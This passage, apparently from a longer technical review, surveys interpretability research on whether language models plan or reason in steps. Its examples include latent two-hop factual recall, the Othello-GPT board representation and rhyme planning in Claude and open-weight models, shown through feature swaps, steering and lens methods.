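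The networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one network to write out the whole board, the boards it wrote often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. These results suggest that a network can learn the board well enough for legal moves without being able to apply that knowledge to new problems. They do not contradict the editing experiments, which tested a different network on its original task.

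To search, the network would have to represent the board and also compare possible moves by an objective, such as finishing with more discs. The neurons that detect legal moves come closest to this, because together they check almost every square, but each one responds to a line already on the board and promotes a single move. On the evidence so far, none of them uses the position its move would lead to, and the final ranking of moves is only the usual token scoring.

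Othello-GPT shows that an accurate representation of the board is not a reliable sign of planning, even though a program needs some representation of the board to plan several moves ahead. Its representation is accurate and affects its predictions, but looking ahead would not have helped it in training, and the parts of the network that researchers have explained are mostly local rules. An optimizer detector that responded to any accurate world model would probably give a false positive on this network.

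The argument is weaker for a network that learns from players who are trying to win. Li and colleagues also trained Othello-GPT on championship games. Its predictions depended on many squares that do not affect whether a move is legal, as expected if the network had learned some strategy. It could have learned rules for recognising strong moves, or it could have compared the positions that different moves lead to. The same question arises for chess networks. The experiments with championship games do not distinguish these possibilities, because they measured which squares affected the predictions, not whether the network represented future positions.

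## Two-step factual questions: stored shortcuts and intermediate steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could use a stored link between Dallas and Austin, two cities that texts often mention together, or it could first recall that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Researchers call the second method latent multi-hop reasoning. Each recalled fact is a hop, and the reasoning is latent because the model does not write down the intermediate answer, Texas.

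A stored link between two cities is closer to memorization, since it covers only that pair. A chain through Texas is more like a short algorithm, because the same two steps would work for any city whose state the model knows. Both routes give the answer "Austin", so the answer alone does not show which one the model used.

### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey and colleagues traced this prompt with an attribution graph. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that push the model to name a capital. Together, these activate features for saying "Austin". They conclude that the model reasons in two steps here, but that this reasoning "coexists alongside" a shortcut.

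They tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the prompt with something other than a capital. These results fit the graph, but suppressing the Dallas features can't separate the two routes because both start with those features.

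Swapping one state's features for another's better distinguishes a stored shortcut from an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues took the California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link from Dallas would still have favoured Austin, so the model must have combined California with the request for a capital. Replacing Texas with other places also worked, but some that were not US states needed stronger activation.

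The swap shows that the chain exists on this prompt, but not how much it normally contributes. Both the chain and the stored link can add to the score for "Austin" in the residual stream. Even if the stored link usually supplied most of that score, a strong enough push towards California could override it.

### Questions designed to exclude shortcuts

The Dallas question is a poor test of reasoning in general, because so many texts mention both Dallas and Austin. One remedy is to leave out questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in the training text. On a test set built to exclude such shortcuts, the best models combined the two facts correctly in 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. Models did much better when they could write out their steps.

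*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that performance drops by nearly a factor of three when direct shortcuts are removed, and concludes that much of the apparent reasoning ability is an illusion. But it gives only the ratio, which would be the same for a fall from 90% to 30% as for one from 15% to 5%. Questions that allow shortcuts also tend to involve famous people and places, which a model may reason about better too, so some of the drop could come from the remaining questions being harder. A single ratio also leaves out a lot of variation, such as the gap between countries and years.

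Researchers can also expose a shortcut by changing one of the facts a model has learned. Suppose they edited a model to place Dallas in California, then asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model would answer Sacramento if it first worked out the state, but would still answer Austin if it used a stored link from Dallas to Austin. According to Pan and colleagues, such edits often fail to carry over to two-step questions because some neurons link the first entity directly to the last.

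In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested the two steps separately. One of their prompts is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate answer is Stevie Wonder. They checked whether an indirect reference to him made the model recall him more strongly than a reference to someone else did. They then checked whether the model used its stored information about his mother. According to Pan and colleagues' summary, Llama 2 models reliably recalled the intermediate answer but often failed to use it.

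### A direct link learned from separate facts

Leaving out pairs that appear together in the training text does not rule out every direct link. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, showed that a network can form one from separate facts. They studied a very simple network in which every input word *x* gives each possible answer *c* a fixed score *W*(*x*, *c*), and the network adds up these scores:

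*S*(*c*) = Σₓ *W*(*x*, *c*).

This network has no room for an intermediate step, since it cannot first find Texas and then look up its capital. It can still answer the Dallas question, as these invented scores show:

| Input word | Texas | California | Austin | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| state | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| capital | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

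"Dallas" and "state" alone give Texas the highest score, 3. Adding "capital" puts Austin ahead. Austin's lead depends on the 1 in the Dallas row, which links Dallas directly to Austin. Without it, Texas, Austin and Sacramento would tie.

The network learned such links without training on any two-step question. It was trained on the separate facts and on examples that repeat the intermediate entity, such as "Texas" followed by "Texas". Without the repetition examples, it failed on two-step questions. With them, the row for Texas has to favour both Texas and Austin, and the row for Dallas has to favour Texas. Training tends to find solutions in which rows share their structure, so the row for Dallas comes to resemble the row for Texas and favours Austin as well.

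Small transformers trained on the same data behaved similarly. GPT-2 had a similar pattern of scores, and its accuracy, like the simple network's, fell as the number of possible first steps grew from one to nine. Accuracy also fell for models in the style of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. Adding fixed scores would produce such a decline. For example, if the network also had to name the capital of the state where the founder of Dallas was born, the row for Dallas would need to favour two capitals, and the other words could not reliably select the right one for every city.

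Lin, Chen and Xu fine-tuned larger language models and found that correct two-step answers consistently coincided with a link between subject and answer. This does not prove that the link produced those answers, but it makes a correct answer weak evidence for a chain, even if the training text never mentioned the subject and the answer together. Finding Texas inside the network would not prove that it used a chain either. In the table, Texas has a positive score in the total, yet the network doesn't use Texas to find Austin.

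### Knowing both facts but missing the answer

Models often fail two-step questions even though they know each fact separately. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions that take two to four steps. Their counts give the share of questions that each model got right, among questions for which it also answered every single-step question correctly:

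| Steps | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% (233 of 531) | 59% (609 of 1,029) |
| 3 | 27% (133 of 499) | 41% (330 of 807) |
| 4 | 19% (42 of 220) | 41% (275 of 672) |

Some of the correct answers may come from shortcuts, so the share that the models reached through a chain could be lower still.

In *Hopping too late* (2024), Biran and others proposed that models can fail two-step questions because the intermediate answer forms too late. As Pan and colleagues summarise it, early layers identify the intermediate entity and later layers use it to complete the answer. If a model stores most of its facts in its early layers, it has to identify Texas before the computation passes the layers that store the state's capital. To test this, Biran and others inserted activations from a later layer into an earlier one and reran the rest of the model. This gave the model more layers to complete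 the second step, and it corrected some of the errors.

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) examined Llama 2 7B's errors on 568 two-step questions about people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold. The model got 52.3% right. In 42.4% of cases it gave the intermediate answer, here Mozart's mother, Maria. In the other 5.3% it skipped the first step and named Mozart's own spouse, Constanze.

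Word order helps explain why the model so often gives the intermediate answer. At the word "mother", the model has read only "Mozart's mother", so the upper layers at that position prepare the answer "Maria". In the failed cases, later positions draw on this information at about layer 28, when only four of the 32 layers remain. These layers raise the score of "Leopold", but they raise the score of "Maria" more. Yu and colleagues agree only partly with Biran and others, since the second step does begin but the intermediate answer still ends with the higher score.

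The Dallas prompt has an easier word order. "The capital of the state containing Dallas" names both relations first, so the model has already read them when it reaches "Dallas". In "Dallas's state's capital", it would have to identify Texas before reading that the question is about a capital. Yu and colleagues say that models are less accurate with this order.

They also added a component that lets lower layers read from higher layers at other positions, and it improved the accuracy of four language models on five reasoning datasets. This fits the view that timing matters, although the component might also have helped for other reasons.

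### Facts learned only on their own

Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the same network can succeed on one question and fail on another when the intermediate answer is ready in both. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. It saw every fact on its own. For 95% of the facts, it also saw two-step questions that combined them, while the other 5% never appeared in such questions. The researchers then tested new combinations:

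| First fact used in two-step training | Second fact used in two-step training | Accuracy of the standard network | Accuracy with repeated layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

If the network had learned that Dallas is in Texas only as a separate fact, it could still learn to answer the Dallas question. But if it had learned that Austin is the capital of Texas only as a separate fact, it would fail the Dallas question, even though it could answer a direct question about the capital of Texas.

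Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network. By layer 5, the network had identified the intermediate entity. They replaced its representation of that entity with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. As training went on, the network gave the right answer more often after this replacement, and its accuracy on new questions rose at the same time. The network had therefore learned a representation of the intermediate entity that it could reuse in different contexts.

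The upper layers caused the failures. When the network answered a question about a single fact, a linear function could predict the final vector almost perfectly from the vector at layer 5. The lower layers had already found the answer, and the upper layers only had to pass it on. But in a two-step question, the upper layers had to look up the second fact, and they had learned to do so only for facts that appeared as the second step in training.

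This account resembles that of Biran and others in placing the second fact in layers that have already run by the time the intermediate answer is ready. But in Zhang and colleagues' network, the upper layers could have performed the second step if training had required it. They confirmed this with a looped version of the network, in which the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four. The layers that look up separate facts therefore run twice, and the second pass can start from the intermediate answer. The last column of the table shows the results. On questions in ordinary language, a looped network got 79% right when only the second fact was missing from two-step training, and 66% when both facts were.

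A large language model's training text is less tidy than this. Writers refer to "the capital of" a country or state in many contexts, so a model may often have had to look up such facts partway through a longer computation. This could be one reason why models answer two-step questions correctly so much more often when the intermediate answer is a country than when it is a year. It is probably not the only reason, because models also represent the intermediate answer internally more often on the kinds of question they handle well. The first step may therefore often fail too when the intermediate answer is a year.

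### Answers that appear before the intermediate step

If the model chains the two steps, Texas should also appear in earlier layers than Austin. Liu and colleagues tested this with a method called Patchscopes. They took a vector from one layer of the model, inserted it into a separate prompt designed to elicit a description, and noted which entities appeared in the output. They recorded the earliest layer from which they could read each entity.

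On two-step questions, Liu and colleagues could read the intermediate answer in earlier layers than the final answer, as expected. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer was readable at the subject's position from layer 4.6 on average, and the final answer at the last position from layer 10.1. On four-step questions the order was reversed, with the final answer readable from layer 4.2 but the first intermediate answer only from layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and found that it became more common as the number of steps increased. An intermediate answer that appears later cannot have produced the earlier trace of the final answer.

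They suggest that a model's early layers recall many facts that the question makes likely, including possible final answers, and that attention in later layers extracts the relevant ones. The model therefore does not strictly work through one fact after another. For example, given a long question that begins with Dallas and asks for a continent, the early layers might recall North America before the model has worked out any of the places in between.

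Whether the early trace affects the answer seems to depend on the model. Liu and colleagues disturbed activations at different positions and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early layers near the end of the question mattered more than early layers at the subject, but the ones near the end mattered much less in Llama 3 8B, a stronger model. Weaker models may therefore rely more on the early recall as a hint.

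Like a powerful probe, Patchscopes may derive the answer itself, which may make the answer seem to appear earlier than it does. Liu and colleagues filtered out noisy descriptions to check their results, but filtering would not remove this problem. Their finding is still a good reason not to assume that models answer long questions by working through the steps in order. It is less relevant to the Dallas question, which has only two steps and for which the swap to California is more direct evidence.

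### Arithmetic that ignores order

Models also take shortcuts in arithmetic. Pan and colleagues describe research in which models had to answer multi-step problems without writing down any working. The models often treated the operations as if their order did not matter.

For example, let *x* = 8 − 3 and *y* = 12 − *x*, so *y* is 7. A model that tracks the numbers and the minus signs, but not which number to subtract from which, could not tell 12 − 5 from 5 − 12. The same shortcut would always work if the problem contained only additions, so it is a heuristic rather than a plain mistake.

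According to Pan and colleagues, this shortcut worked for problems that followed a fixed template, but performance collapsed when the statements came in random order. They take this as proof that the models had not learned a robust sequential procedure. The collapse alone seems to be weaker evidence. If *y* = 12 − *x* comes before *x* = 8 − 3, the model reaches the second step before it has the information for the first. A model that can do the steps in order might fail here for the same reason that Llama 2 7B struggles with "Mozart's mother's spouse". Treating subtraction as addition is more specific evidence, because a model that followed the steps would not make that error even in a familiar template.

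### What counts as an intermediate step

The simple network that adds up scores shows why finding "Texas" in a model's activations does not prove that Texas is an intermediate step. The model must also derive Texas from the first part of the question and use it to answer the second. If it does, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer to the correct one for that state. The swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku meets this standard, since replacing Texas with California changed the answer to Sacramento. A stricter test would also change what the question asks about the state. If it asked for the largest city, the same California features should lead to Los Angeles. That would show that the model combines a state with a question about it, rather than relying on a stored link from California to Sacramento that any mention of a capital triggers.

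Researchers can observe the whole process in small networks. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer on prompts that contain all the necessary facts. For the Dallas example, such a prompt would link Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, mix in four unrelated chains, such as one from Oakland to California to Sacramento, and end with "Dallas".

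At first, the network learned only to tell final answers from intermediate ones, since Texas appears both as the answer to one fact and as the subject of another, while Austin appears only as an answer. It gave Austin, Sacramento and the ends of the other chains roughly equal probabilities. After about 800 training steps, its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. After this jump, the first layer marks each entity with the one before it in its fact, so Texas carries a mark for Dallas and Austin a mark for Texas. At the final "Dallas", the second layer finds the entity marked with Dallas and copies Texas. The third layer uses Texas to find Austin in the same way.

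With only one chain of facts in the prompt, guessing would also give Austin every time. Guo and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B could solve such prompts, but guessed when a second chain was present. After a little fine-tuning, the models learned to ignore the second chain. A researcher who tested the original models without distracting facts would therefore have wrongly concluded that they were using a two-step procedure.

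Guo and colleagues' trained network does two lookups, using the result of the first as the input to the second. Each lookup only compares "Dallas" or "Texas" with the labels on many other words to find a match. The network does not evaluate how well several possible answers would satisfy the question, so this is not a search, though the many comparisons might make it look like one.

A network could answer the Dallas question by search, taking Austin, Sacramento and other capitals as candidates, finding each one's state, checking whether that state contains Dallas, and choosing the capital that passes. This would work backward from possible answers to the question. The features that Lindsey and colleagues identified in Claude 3.5 Haiku work forward from Dallas to Texas to Austin, using almost the same facts. The stored link needs even less computation because it goes directly to Austin.

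Adding steps does not turn composition into search either. In Guo and colleagues' mechanism, each additional step takes another layer, but the model still follows a single path. Even working backwards from a goal can involve no choice. Pan and colleagues describe a small transformer that finds paths through tree diagrams by starting at the goal and climbing one level per layer. Every point in a tree has only one parent, so climbing is also a chain of lookups. When the tree is too deep for this method, the same network comes closer to search, because it works on several partial paths in parallel and looks one step ahead to decide where to go.

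## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the Dallas question, Claude 3.5 Haiku works forward from the city to the state to the capital, and the answer is the next word it writes. In a rhyming couplet, the rhyming word comes at the end of a line, so the earlier words have to lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most likely word at each step, the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and that changing these features changed the line.

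### Two ways to reach "rabbit"

The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot. The model could improvise, writing an ordinary sentence about hunger and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. Or it could choose "rabbit" before it writes "His", then build a line that ends with it. Both methods could produce the same couplet, but the model's internal activity would be different.

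If the model improvises, the rhyme should matter only at the end of the line. One path would promote words that rhyme with "grab it", another would promote words that fit after "starving", and the model would output "rabbit" because both paths promote it. Haiku combines two paths in a similar way when it adds 36 and 59. No features for "rabbit" would be active at the line break, and the model would choose earlier words such as "like" without regard to the rhyme. A model that improvises risks reaching a point where no rhyming word makes sense.

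If the model plans forward, features for "rabbit" should be active at the line break, and later positions should use them. The model may also plan backward, choosing the words in the middle of the line so that they lead to "rabbit".

An intermediate possibility is that the model stores only the sound of "grab it" at the line break and chooses a word with that sound when it reaches the end of the next line. Good evidence for planning therefore has to distinguish a planned word from a stored sound.

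Language models can learn to plan ahead even though they are trained to predict one word at a time, because training improves predictions at every position and attention heads near the end of a line can read what the model stored at the line break. A feature for "rabbit" may do little to help the model predict "His" but still help it predict "rabbit" several words later. According to Anthropic, the researchers expected improvisation and set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain their finding.

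### Features at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph for the final word, "rabbit", and found that important parts of the graph lay at the line break. Features for the "it" of "grab it" activate features for rhyming with sounds such as "it" and "eet". These rhyming features activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate-word features then contribute to features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit" as the output. Other groups of features promote earlier sounds in the word, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

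A search would also require two candidates to be active at once, but that alone is not enough to show a search. To test the graph, the researchers intervened on Haiku itself.

### Replacing the planned word

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a sensible line ending in "habit", the other candidate in the graph. When they injected a feature for "green" there, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that no longer rhymed.

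The "green" feature came from a separate poem and is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, so it is not specific to rhymes. When it was injected, the model put "green" at the end of the line, as if it uses the line break to look up how the line should finish. Injecting such a general feature might instead have made the model more likely to mention green anywhere in the line, as an earlier mention of the colour might.

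A further experiment supports this reading. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at one position at a time, then measured the probability of a different final word. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. This is unsurprising for the suppression, because the features for the planned words are active only there. The injection is more informative, because adding "green" nearer to the end of the line did not work, even though it might have seemed a more direct way to make the model say it.

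### The words before the rhyme

To test whether the plan affects more than the last word, the researchers computed a second graph for "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features at the line break promote features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". The model therefore produced "like" partly because it leads naturally to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with wording that suited "habit".

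This is the best evidence that the model plans a word and not just a sound. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so a plan for the sound alone would be the same for both and could not explain why the earlier wording changed.

Lindsey and colleagues then let the model rewrite the whole second line after each intervention, and used 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often the line ended in each word. The model restructured the line to reach a final word that matched the intervention.

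They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the injected word. One poem began with the moon's "gentle light", and without an injection the model ended the second line in "night". With "green" injected, the line ended in "the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it described the path of "a lone white rabbit". With "green" injected into a poem about a bot named Claude, the model wrote that the bot tried to be "helpful and green".

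A random poem would hardly ever end in "rabbit", so 70% is a large effect. However, the exact figure depends on what counts as a success. One success the researchers show for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". This suggests that the injected feature represents the word's meaning as well as the word itself, which would be useful for building a line around it. It also suggests that the 70% may include some near misses.

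Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light", so if the model reliably checked a planned word against the first line before using it, it should have rejected both. In the successful cases, it wrote towards the injected word anyway. The model seems to choose the rhyme before or at the line break, and the later steps mostly follow that choice. In some of the other 30% of cases, the model might have rejected the word, but the injection might also have been too weak.

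### How often the model plans

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that Haiku may sometimes improvise, or that the replacement model may lack a feature for the planned word in some poems, so the graph can't show the plan. A missing feature is not enough to tell which explanation applies to a given poem.

The 70% success rate shows that the model can use a word injected at the line break, but not how often it plans a rhyme there on its own. For example, Haiku might improvise an easy rhyme such as "night" after "light" and still follow an injected plan. The two figures are therefore compatible with a model that plans nearly every couplet or one that plans about half of them.

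The detailed evidence comes mainly from one couplet, which the researchers chose because they could interpret it. Anthropic says a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, so checking hundreds of poems this way would be slow. The interventions show that Haiku planned this couplet, but one chosen example is weak evidence of how Haiku writes poetry in general, or of whether it plans in prose, where no rhyme fixes the end of a sentence.

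Haiku's weights are not public, so researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the interventions. They can only look for the same mechanism in open models. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) did this and found that most of the models tested did not rely on the rhyme information at the line break.

### A planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has since reported planned words in newer Claude models, using methods that do not depend on the features of a replacement model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer *l*, they computed the matrix

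*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*_{final,t′} / ∂*h*_{l,t}],

where *h*_{l,t} is the residual stream at layer *l* and position *t*, and *h*_{final,t′} is the stream near the end of the model at the same or a later position *t*′. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. They averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by *J*ₗ and then by the model's last matrix gives a score for every token.

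Including later positions matters for detecting planning because, at a line break, the next word gives little information about the rhyme. A method that reads only the model's next prediction can therefore miss the plan. Gurnee and colleagues compared their Jacobian lens with the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's next-token predictions. On a set of rhyming prompts, the tuned lens recovered almost none of the expected rhyme words at the line break. The logit lens, which applies the model's last matrix directly, did better than the tuned lens but substantially worse than the Jacobian lens.

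In their main example, the first line was "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and Sonnet 4.5 finished the couplet with "the coming fight". The researchers then swapped the strengths of the directions for "fight" and "light" in the model's activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" matters most because it came before the rhyme word. It resembles the change to "like" in Haiku's couplet.

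However, this example is less conclusive than the experiments on Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every position, so the result doesn't show that the model read the plan from the start of the line. "Morning" is also closely related to "light", so adding the direction for "light" might have favoured "morning" directly, without the model working towards a planned ending. A planned word with a less obvious link to the words before it would make a better test. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes such a swap as changing the whole line, but in this example the reported change affects only the last two words.

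Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position in Sonnet 4.5, sparing those for words the model was about to say. The model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but it wrote worse sonnets than an intact Haiku 4.5, which is a smaller model. It may have lost its planned rhymes, but the removal also damaged translation, summaries and multi-step reasoning, so it may instead have lost other information, such as what the poem was about.

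### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied the carrot couplet again, this time in Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending.

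A description like this is weak evidence by itself, because the copy that writes it may work out "rabbit" on its own, as a powerful probe might. The copy also invents details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that one description of the couplet referred to a line about wearing a white jacket, but the text contained no such line.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the description by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then reconstructed an activation from each version. With Δ as the difference between the two reconstructions, they replaced the activation *h* at the line break with

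*h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. From α = 0.5, which adds a vector half as long as the activation itself, the model stopped ending the line in "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. One new line described the hunger as "like a ferocious mouse".

The intervention worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer or extend over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may not fully preserve it. They also note that the edited description contains the word "mouse", so the edit may have made that word more likely in general instead of replacing a plan.

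Without the intervention, Opus 4.6 wrote exactly the same second line as Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues had published that line in March 2025, almost a year before the release of Opus 4.6, so it may have been in the newer model's training data. In that case, "rabbit" at the line break could be part of a memorized line, and a new couplet would be a better test of planning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried a stricter intervention. They replaced the original activation's direction entirely with that of the reconstruction from the edited description, rather than adding a difference to the activation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan, it consistently made the model end the line in "mouse". A second method therefore supports the finding that Haiku has a plan at the line break, while the evidence that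 Opus 4.6 stores its rhyme in the same place is much weaker.

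## Tests for rhyme planning in open-weight models

Studies of whether open-weight models plan rhymes as Claude 3.5 Haiku does have reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One group reports planning in all 23 models it tested, while another found that only one of the 14 models it tested uses rhyme information stored at the line break.

Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "fright" and the model ends the second in "night". The model may have stored the rhyme at the line break and used it later, or it may have attended to "fright" only when generating the last word. Changing the activations at "fright" would alter the rhyme in both cases, whereas changing them at the line break would alter it only if the model uses what it stored there.

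### Planning and improvisation in Gemma 2 2B

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They broke its activations into features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent each activation with only a few active features.

In this test, the model counts as planning a later word if a feature meets two criteria. First, the feature must encode the word, meaning that the word is among the top tokens the logit lens gives for the feature's direction. Second, the feature must influence the words before the planned one. Suppressing it has to change the next token and at least one token after that, and remove the planned word from the output. If a feature encodes the word but affects the output only immediately before the model writes that word, this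 counts as improvisation.

Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No set of features met both criteria at any point in the line. Some of the features behind "habit" represented sounds such as "et", and others represented compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" itself mattered only at the last step. The researchers' working hypothesis is that the model improvised by combining sound and meaning at the end.

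The test used only one couplet, and its criteria require a feature for a particular word. If the model had stored only the sound of "grab it" and used that to shape the line, the test could have missed it. The autoencoders also covered only the outputs of the MLP layers, so they could have missed information that attention heads carry.

The criteria did detect planning in the same model when it wrote short Python programs. Of 60 tasks the model solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the rest unclassified. One task was to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Eight tokens before it wrote that "1", the model wrote a comma so that it could add the sorting instruction. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and sorted the pairs wrongly.

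Another example suggests that the criteria can also be too loose. In a program for tetrahedral numbers, the earliest feature that counted as planning a "2" in the formula was active at the word "find" in the request. The model reads from left to right, so at that point it had not yet read what to find. That feature can hardly be a plan for the formula, even though suppressing it disrupted the program.

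### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) define forward planning as representing properties of a later word at an earlier position, and backward planning as using that representation to choose the words in between. Under this definition, representing the rhyme sound alone counts as a plan. They tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

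Their data covered ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light". Each family had 85 first lines for training and 20 for testing. To steer a model from one family to another, they added a vector

*v* = 1.5 (*m*₂ − *m*₁)

to the residual stream at one layer and one position, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average activations there for the original and the target family. They tried both the last word of the first line and the line break, and sampled 50 second lines for each test line, which gives 1,000 couplets for each pair of families.

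Steering at the last word worked in every model. In nearly all of them, the steered second line rhymed with the target family about as often as the unsteered second line had rhymed with the first line. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

The last-word result alone is weak evidence of planning. The intervention typically worked in the lower layers, where changing the rhyme family may have the same effect as replacing "brick" with "rain" in the input. A model that only looks back at the end of the line would then also rhyme with "rain".

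Maar and colleagues therefore also tested the words before the rhyme. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B might continue "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete "And stood for years, enduring every". If the wording led towards the rhyme, the model should produce a word in "-ick" more often than chance, which they estimated from how often other rhyme families appeared. All the models did better than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led to the original one.

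This is evidence of some backward planning, but it does not show how early in the line the planning starts. The two words before a rhyme can make that rhyme likely even if the model did not plan the rest of the line. Topic may also contribute, since a line about darkness tends to suit "night" whether or not the model planned to rhyme. Steering reduces this problem because the first line keeps its original topic, but the steering vector may carry some of the average meaning of lines that end in "night" and "light".

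### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses stricter criteria. Forward planning requires an internal representation that causes the model to write a particular word or concept at some point after the next token. Backward planning requires that the same representation also cause the model to write a context that suits that word or concept. For example, a model may already represent Austin when it reads "The capital of Texas", but this does not count as backward planning for the word "is", because the model would write "is" anyway.

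They began with sentences that require only a short plan, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" before "accountant", so it needs some information about the noun when it chooses the article. They used 458 such descriptions, 105 of which required "an", and 360 subtraction problems such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which continues with "is 1".

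All five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B, usually wrote "a" when it was correct. The two smallest never wrote "an", while the 14B model wrote it in over 80% of the cases that required it. In the subtraction problems, the 8B and 14B models always wrote "is" when it was correct. Smaller models often wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but did not use its result to choose the verb.

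Hanna and Ameisen traced these choices with attribution graphs. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activated others that promote "an". Setting the features for the noun to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in failed cases made it much more likely. The effects shrank when the researchers prevented the other features from responding, so the model does not just associate "accountant" directly with "an". The same interventions made little difference on sentences that needed "a", perhaps because the model defaults to "a".

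Spanish articles were harder for the models. None chose "la" correctly more than about 60% of the time, and the researchers found few features for the planned nouns. They conclude that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task rather than learning one general mechanism.

Maar and colleagues also found that steering a question towards a different answer changed the article in all 23 models. They then tested in Gemma 3 27B whether a verb can change without a plan for the number. For the question "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost", steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1". The steering vector must therefore have changed something about the answer as well as the verb. However, this was a favourable example. Across all the questions whose answer was 3,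 steering produced "1" only 9% of the time.

### Looking back for the rhyme in Qwen3

To test longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14B model completed about 60% with an exact rhyme. For example, it followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

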